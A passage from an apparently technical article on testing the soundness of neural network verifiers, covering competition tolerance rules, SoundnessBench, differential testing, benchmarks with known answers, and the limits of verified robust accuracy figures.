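A rule that allows a tolerance can penalise a correct proof, because a property may be true even when an input comes within 10⁻⁶ of violating it. Ladner and colleagues describe a compromise for 2026. The organisers run every counterexample in a fixed software environment, and the input must lie exactly within the permitted region. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample counts against any tool that reported a proof. If the output violates it only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that found the counterexample receives full points, but other tools are not penalised. Two contradictory verdicts can therefore both earn points. This matters for the 2026 version of SoundnessBench,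 which has 60 properties on two networks, because hidden counterexamples tend to lie close to the boundary between labels.

Rerunning the network also exposed a late bug in Agate, a new entrant in 2026. The bug corrupted the counterexamples Agate reported, and the developer has since fixed it.

Tools can also give different verdicts because they interpret the same property differently. The competition's original file format had no precisely defined syntax, so each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers accepted slightly different files. A new version, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and shared parsers.

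### Comparing tools and testing their bounds

Differential testing runs several programs on the same problem and looks for disagreements. *DeepGalaxy* (2022) applies it to verifiers by repeatedly altering a network and its specification, and treats a crash or an inconsistent verdict as a bug. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) starts from a disagreement between two verifiers and runs the network on the claimed counterexample. If the output violates the property, the verifier that reported a proof is faulty. Otherwise, the verifier that reported the counterexample is faulty. DelBugV then shrinks the network while preserving the error, which makes the bug easier to locate.

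Comparing verifiers' verdicts does not reveal a mistake that the verifiers share. For example, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave the same wrong verdicts on the average-pooling networks because they used the same library.

ACT, another entrant in 2026, compares its abstract bounds with sampled runs of the network. This can expose an unsound transformer even when the final verdict is right or "unknown". For example, a single run on the input 0 would reveal the faulty rule for weighted sums that gave the absolute-value network an output range of [1, 1]. But samples can miss an error if the bounds leave out only a small part of the reachable values, and comparing bounds cannot detect a verifier that computes correct bounds and then skips a subproblem.

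### Properties with known answers

SAT ReLU, another competition benchmark with known answers, translates logical formulas into networks. A network has an input that violates the property exactly when its formula is satisfiable, and half of the 100 formulas are. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA answered all 100 correctly, even though two of them gave false proofs on SoundnessBench.

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, construct properties that are true for a simple mathematical reason but hard for a verifier to prove. One construction uses the function

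t + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b),

which equals t for every x in [a, b]. If the input region lies inside that interval, the layers that follow always receive the same value, however complicated they are. Another uses the fact that ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c) is never negative when b > c. An analysis that relaxes the two ReLUs separately may lose this fact. None of five verifiers proved more than 36 of the 46 properties of this kind within ten minutes each.

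On the full set of 225 true properties, several verifiers wrongly returned "refuted", mostly because of numerical tolerances. These errors occurred, for instance, when the permitted perturbation was 99.9% of the smallest one that changes the label.

A verifier can give a false proof only when the property is false, so Troxell and colleagues also tested perturbations slightly larger than the smallest one that changes the label. These tests revealed a bug in a popular verifier, which gave false proofs because it mishandled properties that can fail in several ways. For example, an image of a 7 is misclassified if any of the nine other digits scores higher than 7. The developers have since fixed the bug. The test relies on a mixed-integer solver to determine which properties are true, and that solver also has rounding errors.

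General program verifiers also make mistakes on neural network code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests them on 912 problems with known answers. Most verdicts were inconclusive, and about 3% were wrong. One tool, CBMC, wrongly reported 121 safe programs as unsafe. Some correct answers may be "lucky guesses", because a verifier that answered at random would be right about half the time.

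### Reading a verified accuracy figure

Each of these tests can show that a verifier contains an error, but a verifier that passes them all may still be unsound. SoundnessBench's 206 false properties come from 26 small networks, so they are not a random sample of the false properties a user might encounter. If they were, a verifier that proved none of them would have an error rate below about 1.4%, with 95% confidence. Bugs also usually affect particular operations. The pooling bug caused no errors on networks without pooling layers, so any number of tests on those networks would have missed it. A verifier that times out on a false property also passes the test, although its proof code may never have reached the faulty step.

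Papers often report "verified robust accuracy", the percentage of test images that a network classifies correctly and a verifier reports as robust. If all the verifier's proofs are correct, this figure is a lower bound on the percentage of images for which the network is both correct and robust. An attack gives an upper bound. For the MNIST network that Salman and colleagues trained on adversarial examples, the two bounds were about 66% and 84%, so a faulty verifier could report 80% without contradicting any counterexample the attack had found.

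The figure therefore depends on the software being correct for the network's particular layers and for the way the property is written, and on rounding not invalidating the proofs. A false "proved" always raises a tool's score, so these errors do not average out when researchers compare tools. The risk is greatest where only one verifier claims success, which is also where a new method appears most valuable. A second verifier is a useful check if it does not share the code that computes the bounds. VNN-COMP's organisers eventually want to require a checkable proof with every "proved" verdict.
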